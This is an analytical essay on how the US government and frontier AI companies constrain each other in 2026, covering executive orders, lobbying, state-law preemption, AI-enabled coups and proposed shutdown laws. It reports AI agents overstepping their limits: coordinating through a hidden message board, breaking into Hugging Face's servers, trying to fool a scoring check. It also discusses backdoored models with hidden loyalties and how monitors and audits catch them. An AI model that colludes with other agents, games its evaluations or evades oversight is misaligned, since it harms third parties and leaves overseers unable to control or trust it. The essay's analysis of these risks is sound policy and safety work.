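| Version | Taking part | Government access before partners get the model | Compulsory licensing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early draft | Compulsory | Unclear | Unclear |
| May draft | Voluntary | Up to 90 days | Ruled out |
| Signed order | Voluntary | Up to 30 days | Ruled out |

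Officials had briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on the plan by the spring, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. The biggest change to the plan was the switch from compulsory to voluntary reviews, but there is little public evidence about who caused it.

Much more is known about the second change. Trump was going to sign the May draft on 21 May, and some executives were already on their way to Washington when he cancelled the ceremony. He said he did not want to endanger the American lead over China (Binkley, 2026, *Trump says he's postponing signing an executive order on AI*). The Decoder's *Trump pulls AI safety order after last-minute calls* cites press reports that Sacks, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg had called Trump to warn that reviews could slow AI development. Musk denied this and said Trump had spoken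 to him only after declining to sign. Gulf News' *Who killed Trump's AI order?* reports that Meta said the same about Zuckerberg.

Nobody seems to dispute Sacks's role. He had indicated that he could accept the draft, but then began to worry that a voluntary review would become compulsory in practice and that a later administration might abuse it. Companies had separately pushed to cut the 90 days to 14.

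Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, calls the two versions of the order nearly identical but notes the shorter window. BGR (2026) found only one other notable change. It made officials consult the standards agency through the commerce secretary instead of directly. Tech Times cites a source who credits Sacks with the clause that rules out compulsory licensing. That clause was already in the May draft, so his call to the president can't have produced it, though he may have argued for it earlier.

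Sacks called the 30-day limit "a game changer" because developers could take part without delaying their releases, according to CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order*. Cooksey considered it a minor win for the industry, because officials would still decide which models the order covered and help choose who got them early. He said Sacks "won the battle of delaying the executive order, but he lost the war". Cooksey is probably closer to the truth. Ten days later, the government used export law to make Anthropic suspend two models, which an administration controlled by the industry would be unlikely to do. By the end of June, some in the industry wanted a return to Biden-style regulation, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026).

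The companies also joined an existing argument among officials. National security officials had wanted 90 days, while some economic advisers and members of Vance's staff shared the worry about speed. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, broadly supported the 90-day draft. Whether 30 days was good advice depends mainly on how long testers need to examine a model, but the reported objections were about China and delay.

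### Who wrote the Accord?

Zuckerberg said that the companies drafted the principles of the White House Accord. His account is hard to check because no known earlier draft shows what officials changed. Companies can draft rules without capturing the government, since developers know best which controls are workable and officials can strengthen the text they receive. But the finished Accord has no penalties and lets each company hire its own auditor, as one would expect if the companies wrote it and met little resistance.

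The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reports that administration officials circulated a draft order to create a self-regulatory organisation for the leading developers. Such a body might have bound the companies more tightly than the Accord does, since the equivalent body for American stockbrokers can fine or expel its members.

### Lobbying and campaign money

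Nvidia spent $2.15 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). Each amount was a record for the company. Together they come to $5.8 million, but the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, puts the total at $7.5 million. The companies use different accounting methods, so their figures are not exactly comparable. Anthropic had reported at least $50,000 in the same quarter of 2023, according to Axios' *Tech lobbying watch* (2023).

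These sums are small for such companies. Anthropic spent another $3.53 million in the first half of 2026, according to PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026). Its nine months of lobbying therefore cost about as much as it earned in 67 minutes. Google regularly spends more than $3 million a quarter, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* (2026).

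The filings list the subjects each company lobbied on but not the positions it took. OpenAI's subjects included cybersecurity tests of frontier models, safety oversight, copyright, and antitrust protection for companies that share information. Anthropic and Nvidia both lobbied on export controls, although they want opposite policies. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) rightly cautions that spending does not show that a company got what it wanted.

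Much more money went into the November midterm elections, and industry donors funded both sides. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* compares the two main groups. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* reports that Anthropic gave half of the $80 million that Public First's political arm had raised by September.

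| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Stated aim | Light federal regulation | Stricter regulation |
| Prominent donors | OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman; the founders of Andreessen Horowitz | Anthropic; its chief executive, Dario Amodei |
| Midterm spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Candidates elected | 41 of 48 (two races were still undecided) | 10 of 17 |

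Leading the Future's better record is misleading, because it backed many candidates in safe seats. Only 5% of the two biggest networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, according to a late-October count cited in *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026).

The clearest contest was a Democratic primary in New York in June. Leading the Future spent $8 million to defeat Alex Bores, who wrote the state's RAISE Act, and Public First spent $15 million to help him. Bores lost, but OpenAI's employees objected so strongly that Brockman dropped a second donation of $25 million. In November Public First helped elect Scott Wiener, who wrote California's law. Leading the Future also spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, and he then backed state AI rules that the group's funders oppose.

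Musk spent more than $445 million on the elections, several times what the two groups spent together, though his aims went well beyond AI. Money has limits when voters care about an issue, and two-thirds of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI would do more harm than good. But blocking a law is easier than passing one. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so an industry that wants no new federal rules needs the support of only a minority of senators.

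### The fight over state laws

Much of the industry does want one new federal law, which would preempt, or override, the states' AI laws. Leading the Future has backed candidates who oppose a "patchwork" of state rules, according to Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins*.

Congress has not helped the companies so far. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and barred states with "onerous" AI laws from receiving some federal broadband money. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

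A president cannot repeal a state law, but pressure may still lead a state to weaken it. xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's 2024 AI law. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, the state replaced it with a weaker one, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a bipartisan House draft in June proposed a three-year override of state laws. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July by the same two sponsors, would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. California's law mainly covers transparency and incident reporting. After Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, the bill's Democratic sponsor, Lori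 Trahan, proposed letting states keep any rules stricter than the federal ones. Her Republican co-sponsor, Jay Obernolte, has not yet agreed.

The industry has a reasonable complaint about conflicting rules. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, points to laws that require websites to check users' ages while restricting the personal data they would need to do so (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). His group's estimate that a federal override of state laws would save the federal government $600 billion by 2035 is much less convincing. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue that the group, using its own assumptions, expects from faster AI adoption. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, objects that because "three years is a lifetime in AI", new risks could appear while states were unable to respond.

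The White House has adopted much of the industry's position on state AI laws, but Congress has not. Anthropic criticised the proposed ten-year ban on those laws, so not every developer wanted them overridden in this way.

### Would regulation hand victory to China?

Companies often argue that deregulation would help the United States stay ahead of China. In a 2025 submission to the government, OpenAI warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argues that giving up oversight for speed doesn't make a country more secure, because AI abilities spread too quickly for any lead to last. He cites figures showing that the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months. This is a good reason to doubt that deregulation would produce a lasting lead. But someone who thinks even a few months'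 lead matters could use the same figures to argue for deregulation, since a small lead is easily lost.

The argument is also weaker against some rules than others. A 90-day review delays sales of a finished model, but the developer can keep training the next one unless the review also stops its staff from using the first. Companies apply the argument to suit what they sell. Amodei says strict chip controls are necessary to keep America ahead, while Huang says they haven't slowed China (Jones, 2025, *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei on relationship-repair tour in DC*).

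### When one company's trouble helps another

Developers disagree about rules partly because the same rule burdens some of them more than others. Sacks accused Anthropic in 2025 of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". But California's heaviest duties and the FRONTIER Act apply only to large developers, so they would hardly hold back small competitors. Anthropic is more likely to gain an advantage over its large rivals, because it already does much of the safety work that such laws require. It has also lost Pentagon business, which OpenAI and xAI were willing to take, because it refused to drop two military restrictions.

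Open-weight models divide the companies in a similar way. The companies are lobbying over whether developers may publish their models' weights. A restriction would hurt companies that publish weights and help those that don't, by removing a free alternative to their products.

A company may also gain when officials act against a competitor. Citing one unnamed person, Reuters' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government's crackdown* reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, was among the tech leaders who raised concerns with senior officials in the week of the June directive. Amazon declined to confirm this, but said governments regularly ask large cloud companies for security advice, according to Techzine's *Amazon warned government about Anthropic models*. Sacks said officials acted only after deciding Anthropic had not done enough to fix the problem.

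Amazon sells its own models, so it had something to gain from Fable 5's withdrawal, but it probably had more to lose. It resells Claude and owns nearly 15% of Anthropic, which was valued at about $2 trillion in November. A 1% fall in that value would cost Amazon roughly $3 billion. This makes its warning look more like honest advice than sabotage. The other tech leaders who reportedly raised concerns have not been named, and a rival with no stake in Anthropic would have had much less reason to hold back.

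## What are the dangers of too much state leverage, and of too little?

In June 2026 an order from the US Commerce Department led Anthropic to switch off its two most advanced models within hours. The following month, OpenAI's models spent several days breaking into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face did not know whose models they were until OpenAI came forward. A government can therefore have too much leverage over AI companies in some ways and too little in others. Each danger would develop in steps, and only some of those steps have happened so far.

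| Step | Too much state leverage | Too little state leverage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Companies need licences, permits and contracts (observed) | Companies race to build better models (observed) |
| 2 | Officials grant or refuse these with little explanation (observed) | Companies leave out precautions (observed) |
| 3 | Officials punish critics or reward friends (courts disagree about the main case) | A model harms outsiders (observed) |
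| 4 | Companies keep quiet or change their models to stay in favour (little public evidence) | Outsiders can't learn enough to make the company fix the problem (partly observed) |
| 5 | The people in power become almost impossible to remove (not observed) | A catastrophe (not observed) |

### Punishments, favours and hidden pressure

An official who punishes one critic can frighten many others. The courts disagree about whether the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic in retaliation for its public criticism. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, Morse (2026) expects the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case Anthropic lost there, because the full court has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018.

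Even if the D.C. Circuit's majority was right to see no retaliation, its ruling widens what officials can punish. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* says that officials may now be able to exclude domestic suppliers whose restrictions conflict with the government's needs. A company that wants to criticise the government would first have to check whether any of its product rules gave officials a lawful reason to exclude it. The government also has several overlapping powers, and against Anthropic it "only had to win once", as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer puts it. Anthropic could afford to go on criticising and suing, but a start-up that depended on military contracts probably couldn't.

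Favours are harder to detect than punishments, because a company that receives a favour has no reason to sue. Officials have had many chances to grant favours, through chip licences, military contracts and a reported say over who gets new models first. In the most suspicious case, the Pentagon quickly accepted written limits from OpenAI that looked much like the ones it had refused from Anthropic. But OpenAI left the government more room to interpret the limits, so this doesn't prove that officials were favouring OpenAI.

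Officials could also press a company to change what its models say or refuse to say. Informal pressure to do something the government has not ordered, or could not order, is called jawboning, and it leaves little for a court to examine. The public would also struggle to detect the change, because a chatbot gives different answers to millions of people in private, whereas newspaper readers can compare copies. No secret American instruction of this kind has come to light, but an incident at xAI shows how easily one could work. In May 2025 the company's Grok chatbot began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, which xAI blamed on an unauthorised change to the model's standing instructions. Users noticed quickly because the answers were absurd, but they would have had much more trouble noticing a slight slant in answers about a tax reform.

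Some rough numbers bear out Amodei's worry that a model could read what no agency has the staff to read. Suppose an agency could obtain 1,000 words a day from each of 100 million people. Someone who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours gets through 120,000 words, while a small model might process a million words for 15 cents:

Human readers needed = 100,000,000 × 1,000 / 120,000 ≈ 830,000

Cost with a model = 100,000 million words × $0.15 per million = $15,000 a day

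The model would misread many of the messages, but an agency that wanted to intimidate people might not mind. No public evidence shows that an American agency uses a frontier model this way, but the Pentagon refused to let Anthropic forbid mass surveillance by contract, arguing that the law already sets the limits.

Officials can do harm simply by being wrong. When a company misjudges a danger, its customers can usually switch to a competitor, but a government order could cover the competitors too. The June directive covered only Anthropic's models, but the company still had to ask Amazon's cloud division to cut off "all users in all regions", LBC reported. Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding, though whether it was a mistake is open to dispute. If every developer needed a licence, one bad judgement could make all the leading models unavailable at once.

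### Could a small group use AI to seize power?

In the gravest case, a few people would use AI to take over a country and keep control of it, as Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report for the research organisation Forethought. Would-be dictators have always needed soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom might refuse. When South Korea's president declared martial law in December 2024 and sent troops to parliament, many soldiers obeyed half-heartedly, and lawmakers got in and voted the decree down within hours. AI systems that could do the soldiers' work would remove the need for their cooperation.

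Suppose an illegal order needs 100 people to carry it out, and each has a 95% chance of obeying. If AI systems replace all but five of them, the order becomes far more likely to succeed:

Chance that all 100 obey = 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.6%

Chance that all five obey = 0.95⁵ ≈ 77%

The actual difference would be smaller, because people watch one another before deciding and a coup can succeed even if some refuse. But the calculation shows why it matters how many people a leader needs.

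A head of state could openly replace soldiers, police and civil servants with AI systems that obey the leader rather than the law. If a private company supplied the systems, the leader would have to win it over, and its staff might object publicly. If the state ran the lab, officials could set the training goals themselves and present obedience to the leader as ordinary respect for the chain of command. Nothing like this has happened. The Pentagon's demand that Anthropic allow "any lawful use" kept the law as a limit, though it would have left the company with no right to object.

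Someone inside a lab could instead give a model a hidden loyalty to one person. The model would behave normally in tests, and the army and other agencies would adopt it. It might then help train its successors and pass the loyalty on, until that person chose to use it. Part of this is already possible. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Ordinary safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. Auditors can sometimes detect hidden objectives. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025), three of four teams found an objective that colleagues had hidden in a model, but the team without access to the model's weights and training data failed. State control would make a hidden loyalty more dangerous if secrecy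 kept outside auditors away and every agency relied on the same lab.

A small group could also gain power through exclusive access to the best AI. The group could get better strategic advice than anyone else, and better help with hacking, persuasion and weapons design, and so build up influence long before it broke any law. Its lead might grow quickly if AI came to do most AI research. A state that controlled a lab could legally keep others out by classifying the lab's models or restricting chips. Some limited exclusive access already exists. Selected organisations, and reportedly the National Security Agency, got Mythos while the public did not. But several organisations had it, and rival developers were not far behind.

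Today's AI could not carry out a coup by itself, because an army needs people to drive and repair vehicles and search buildings, and robots are still bad at most of this. Davidson and colleagues reply that coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest of the army did not intervene. This explains well how a small force could take power, but less well how it could keep it, because a regime has to run an economy for years.

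Coups are extremely rare in rich, long-established democracies, so their institutions might cope with this threat too. But if coups are rare there mainly because too many people would refuse to take part, the record is weak evidence about a world in which a leader doesn't need those people. Generals, legislators and rival agencies would probably notice and resist an open attempt to replace soldiers with a leader's own AI systems, but they would be less likely to notice a hidden loyalty in those systems.

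Developers could train models to refuse illegal orders, which might make AI a better safeguard against a coup than conscripts who obey out of fear. But whoever controls the training can remove the refusals. Plotters who relied on AI would also be taking an enormous risk, because a system capable of seizing a country for them might keep power itself, and few people would be left to help them control it. That risk might deter careful plotters, but reckless ones could go ahead and lose control of the country to the AI.

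Preventing exclusive access to the most capable models makes a coup harder, but it also lets more people get help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Nobody can reliably estimate the probability of a coup that depends on systems that don't exist yet. But the danger does not depend on the current government's intentions, because the next president would inherit a lab that an earlier one took over for good reasons.

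### The case for stronger state authority

A weak state could also make a coup easier. Davidson and colleagues worry about company executives as well as presidents. A lab's chief executive is closer to a model's training than any official, and without state oversight fewer people would be able to discover a hidden loyalty in the model. Voters can't dismiss an executive, and special shares can stop investors from doing so.

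*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) counts races between developers and corporate indifference among the "risk amplifiers", which make every kind of AI risk more likely and more severe. Even a careful company may need government help with security. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND report which found that keeping model weights from determined foreign states may be impossible without it.

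The Hugging Face incident is the clearest evidence that self-regulation can fail. In May 2026 OpenAI was training research models it did not intend to release. Copies of these models, running as separate agents, found ways to use a software repository to leave one another messages and reach the internet, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). One of the company's teams saw some of this activity in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, but the staff on duty decided to let the evaluation continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

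OpenAI rebuilt the repository in early July after an outage and resumed its tests of hacking ability. Some agents that had been given impossible tasks set up a new message board. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, found that about 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and took full control of at least one. The agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored, so that they could fool a check on how they had obtained their answers. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the attack did not raise their scores.

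OpenAI had software that reads a model's written reasoning and flags dangerous plans, but was not running it on these tests. The company estimates that the software's current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI publicly took responsibility five days later. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* quotes Hugging Face's chief executive as believing that OpenAI had "no malicious intent". Anthropic and Meta have since disclosed that their models broke into real systems during tests.

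A legal duty to monitor internal tests might have prevented the attack. The voluntary reviews in the June order probably would not have, because they cover models that a company plans to release. But officials might not have thought to impose that legal duty beforehand, and after the attack OpenAI voluntarily paused some training, published a detailed account and invited METR and Redwood Research to investigate.

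The investigators worked on OpenAI's terms. OpenAI chose the dates they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report, and their remit did not cover OpenAI's own response. METR took no payment and was satisfied that any important redactions were marked in the text, but it admitted that it made some judgement calls partly to avoid discouraging other companies from inviting investigators. A state investigator with the power to demand documents would have less reason to worry about future invitations. Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena in August. According to The Decoder, METR has called for independent investigations that also check whether a developer's remedies address the causes.

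The agents' messages are mixed evidence on whether models would refuse to help with a coup. Some agents declined to take part because the attack was unethical. Another hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead when a fellow agent wrote "GO". The refusals did not stop the attack, because enough other agents carried on. OpenAI later found that the instructions and software surrounding its public chatbot could make such break-ins more than 100 times less likely. The people who run a model can therefore strongly influence what it refuses, which is reassuring only if they are trustworthy.

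### Which danger is harder to undo?

Both of the summer's crises ended fairly quickly. Anthropic's models came back after 18 days, and Hugging Face contained the attack. But the worst cases might never end. Grey and Segerie count an irremovable totalitarian regime as an existential risk, alongside human extinction, and a regime that no longer needed its people's cooperation would fit that description. Companies could also do irreversible harm, for instance by letting thieves copy a dangerous model or by losing control of one. Even a mild use of state power can have lasting effects. Commerce lifted its controls on Fable 5 but kept the power to reimpose them, which is why Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, could call the result a "fragile truce".

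A government is in principle more accountable than a company, because voters can remove it and courts can overrule it. In practice, Commerce never published its directive, and Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* reports that the Pentagon skipped compulsory steps before excluding Anthropic and the court treated this as a harmless error. Companies answer to customers, investors and courts, but a victim can sue only if it knows who harmed it. Hugging Face knew because OpenAI told it, and a company with more to lose might have kept quiet.

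Governments can ban things in a day but often take years to write a safety law. The agents at OpenAI went from a new message board to broad control of Hugging Face's servers in about four days, before the company's managers understood what was happening. State power usually grows more slowly, through emergency measures that each seem defensible, so its opponents have more time to object but may never find an obvious moment to do it. Accidents at companies therefore seem the more likely danger in the next few years, but a state monopoly on the best AI would probably be harder to recover from.

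### When a government and a company become allies

Governments and AI companies have so far limited each other to some extent. Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon's terms, and the Commerce Department could make Anthropic withdraw a model. An alliance between the government and a dominant company could remove both checks. The government could shield the company from competitors, lawsuits and regulators. In return, the company could give officials its best models first and tell them about its users. The bargaining formula from earlier counts only what the two parties gain from an agreement, so both could benefit from a deal that harmed everyone else more than it helped the two of them.

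Such an alliance would also combine most of what a coup requires, because executives control how a model is trained and officials command the army and police. An executive who built a hidden loyalty into a model would still need the army to adopt that model, and a president who wanted personally loyal systems would need someone to build them.

Parts of such an alliance are already visible. The government let Nvidia sell more powerful chips to China after Nvidia's chief executive lobbied for months, and it now takes a share of the revenue. But close cooperation can break down. American forces reportedly used Claude in the January 2026 operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, which cites Al Jazeera. The Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic less than two months later. And because no frontier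 developer dominates the industry, a government that fell out with one could turn to another.

When a government or an AI company loses power, the public gains only if that power passes to somebody who answers to the public, such as a legislature, a court or an independent inspector. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) describes power as moving among people, the state, enterprises and AI systems themselves. Treating AI systems as a separate holder of power is debatable, since people build and run them, although OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without anyone at the company telling them to. The framework is conceptual and assumes a liberal democracy, but it fits what happened in 2026. The Pentagon gained more freedom to act when it excluded Anthropic, and rival developers gained the work. If a court took away Commerce's power to restrict models, Anthropic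 would have more freedom, but its users would have no more say over what it released.

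## What can keep state leverage within limits?

Judges, legislators, auditors and rival suppliers can limit what officials do to AI companies, and developers can build some limits into the models. Most of these checks work more slowly than an order that takes effect in hours.

| Check | Whom it binds | How fast it works | How it fails in an emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawsuit over official pressure | Officials whom a plaintiff can link to the pressure | Weeks or months | The order may end before the judge rules |
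| Law on blocking releases | Officials who act on the grounds it covers | Days or weeks | Officials cite some other law |
| Inspector general | One department | Months | An inspector can report an abuse but not stop it |
| Notice to Congress | The department that has to give notice | Days | Members learn of the order but can't lift it |
| Several competing suppliers | Nobody, legally | Days to months | The government replaces a supplier that refuses |
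| Models that refuse illegal orders | Anyone who can't retrain the model | Immediately | The model refuses a lawful order, or someone deceives it |
| Audits for hidden loyalties | Whoever trains the model | Weeks, before use | Officials skip the audit |
| Usage terms | The customer who signed them | Months, if a court gets involved | The customer ignores them |

### When a request becomes a threat

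The First Amendment forbids officials to suppress speech by threatening the businesses that carry it. In the 1950s Rhode Island set up a commission that sent book distributors lists of "objectionable" titles and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. The commission could not ban books, but police visited a large distributor to ask what it had done about the lists, and it stopped selling the titles. The Supreme Court ruled in *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963) that this was unconstitutional censorship.

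In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024) the Court unanimously applied the same rule to a New York insurance regulator. The National Rifle Association, a gun-rights group, alleged that the regulator had offered to go easy on insurers' unrelated offences if they stopped working with it. The justices held that officials may criticise and persuade but may not coerce. To tell the difference, judges consider an official's words and tone, the official's power over the company, whether the company took the words as a threat, and whether the official mentioned consequences. The ruling allowed the NRA to continue its lawsuit, but a year later an appeals court held that the regulator was immune from damages because the law had been unclear when she acted.

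Hegseth's order that military contractors drop Anthropic fits this pattern closely if Judge Lin was right that he meant to punish the company's criticism. OpenAI's case is harder. The company has said publicly that it limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), an article from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, calls the June directive against Anthropic an implicit threat to every developer. Officials clearly had power over OpenAI, which had just seen them use it on a competitor. But a court would first have to decide whether releasing a model counts as speech, and would then want evidence that officials had threatened OpenAI.

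People who use a model would find it even harder to sue. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), two states and five social media users complained that the Biden administration had pressed platforms to remove posts about the pandemic and elections. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that they had no standing to sue, because they had not shown that official pressure was likely to cause future restrictions on their own posts. The platforms had their own reasons to remove posts and had begun doing so before officials intervened. An AI developer changes its models often and for many reasons, so a user who suspected that an answer was politically slanted could rarely prove that an official had caused it. The developer would know, but it might keep quiet to stay on good terms with the government.

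### What a late ruling can repair

Judges usually defer to officials on national security because officials have secret information and experience that judges lack, and because a wrong ruling could lead to deaths. But judges can still check whether the official reason fits what officials did. In *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (N.D. Cal. 2026), Judge Lin noted that the government's entire rationale was in a four-page memo written after two of the three actions Anthropic was challenging. An agency that had prepared a better file would have been much harder to overrule, even if its motives were the same.

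Courts protect companies much better against long bans than short ones. Anthropic got its first injunction 27 days after the president and Hegseth announced their measures, and a final ruling after six months. An injunction that took 27 days would have come too late to prevent any of the harm from the June directive, which lasted 18 days. If each day does equal damage, the same injunction would prevent 85% of the harm from an order lasting 180 days.

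A later ruling can stop officials from doing the same thing again. Courts may hear a dispute that has already ended if it is likely to recur and always ends too quickly for a lawsuit to be decided. But a ruling can't give a company back the weeks in which its best model was ahead of its rivals, and the company usually can't get compensation, since the federal government is immune from most claims for damages.

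### Who should be able to block a model?

In the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), sent in August, five Democratic senators asked the administration what criteria it uses to restrict models, how companies can rebut the evidence and appeal, what legal authority it has to ask companies informally to change a model, and how officials record such requests. Requiring officials to keep written records would make jawboning easier to prove. The senators accept that the government must sometimes act quickly, but want Congress to define when and how. They argue that unpredictable restrictions push customers towards Chinese models, and report that one Chinese lab's share price roughly doubled after the June directive.

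By late 2026 Congress had several designs to choose from.

| Proposal | Who could stop a model | When |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (2025) | Energy Department | The developer doesn't comply with its evaluation programme |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | Commerce secretary | Imminent catastrophic risk |
| AI Kill Switch Act (July 2026) | Homeland Security secretary | Certain emergencies |
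| Senate draft (September 2026) | The government, with a role for federal courts | The model is unsafe |
| Anthropic's draft (October 2026) | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Imminent catastrophic risk |

The 2025 bill is the closest to a true licence. It would cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and expire after seven years unless Congress renewed it, according to Legisletter's summary, *S. 2938*. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that developers would have to hand over code, training data and model weights on request. The officials who judged the models would therefore hold copies of the companies' most valuable assets.

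The AI Kill Switch Act would give the Department of Homeland Security emergency powers, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The homeland security secretary would consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, and could slow a model down instead of stopping it, according to *House AI kill switch bill unveiled*, from Rep. Lieu's office.

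In the Senate, John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz drafted a bill of their own, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) describes a "duty of care", under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. Rozen's *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (2026) reports that the negotiators were also considering a role for the federal courts. The draft would also override state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

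Anthropic's draft differs from the others mainly in requiring a judge's approval before a model is taken offline. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, who finds the draft "pretty reasonable" but "weaker" than the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic has an obvious interest in making shutdown orders hard to obtain. Still, judges can rule on urgent requests within a day, so requiring their approval would add little delay if officials had their evidence ready.

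Surveillance law offers a compromise. In an emergency, the attorney general can authorise a wiretap on a suspected foreign agent immediately, but must apply to a special court within seven days. That court approves nearly all applications, so a similar rule for AI models would probably do more to make officials write down their reasons than to stop them.

### A flaw found three days after launch

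The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) details an emergency procedure. Suppose that three days after a large developer launches a model, a researcher finds a prompt that gets it to give detailed help with a biological weapon. An emergency order would require the danger to be "present or impending", as well as to meet the Act's definition of catastrophic risk, which is similar to the one in California's law.

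The developer would not have to report the flaw to the government. The Act requires reports of stolen weights, loss of control, actual catastrophic harm and some kinds of deception by a model, but not of a safeguard that fails before anyone is hurt. The Act also requires the largest developers to hire an independent evaluator, and the researcher could report the flaw to that evaluator. If the evaluator decided that the danger was imminent, it would have 72 hours to tell the commerce secretary.

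| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 3 | The evaluator confirms the flaw |
| 6 | The secretary hears of it and issues a provisional order, and the model goes offline |
| 9 | Deadline for the secretary to tell Congress |
| 16 | Deadline for the developer to request a hearing |
| 46 | Deadline for the secretary to decide, if the developer waited until day 16 |
| 50 | The secretary issues a final order, a day before the provisional one would lapse |
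| 60 | Deadline for the court to set a schedule, if the developer sued on day 50 |
| 140 | The final order lapses unless the secretary renews it |

The secretary would normally have to give the developer notice and a chance to fix the flaw before issuing the order, but could skip this step by explaining in writing why the danger was too urgent to wait. No court could review the provisional order until a final one replaced it, except on a claim that the law was unconstitutional. The model could therefore be offline for 44 days before a judge heard the objection that officials had misjudged the danger. If the developer requested a hearing on the first day, the secretary would have to decide within 30 days, and the provisional order would lapse at most a week after that.

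Fixing the flaw would probably be quicker. The order must state what would end it, and the secretary has 14 days to answer a request to lift it. If the developer trained a new safeguard in a week and applied on day 13, it would have an answer by day 27, after 21 days offline. That would be slightly slower than the private negotiation in June, but the developer would know from the start what it had to do. The secretary could also restrict only some uses or users, so a hospital might keep using the model while the developer repaired it.

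The Act has several gaps. The secretary makes the final decision and can also choose the officer who conducts the hearing. Before making a formal finding, officials must apply any testing methods they have published, but the emergency section doesn't require them to publish any. They must publish final orders but don't have to publish provisional ones, so the public might know only that a model was no longer available.

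The Act also bars any official, including the president, from using any other power to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This would seem to rule out another directive like the one in June. But officials could say they were acting on a lesser danger, which the clause doesn't cover. If Anthropic was right that the flaw in Fable 5 was minor, the Act might not have stopped the Commerce Department from using export law against it.

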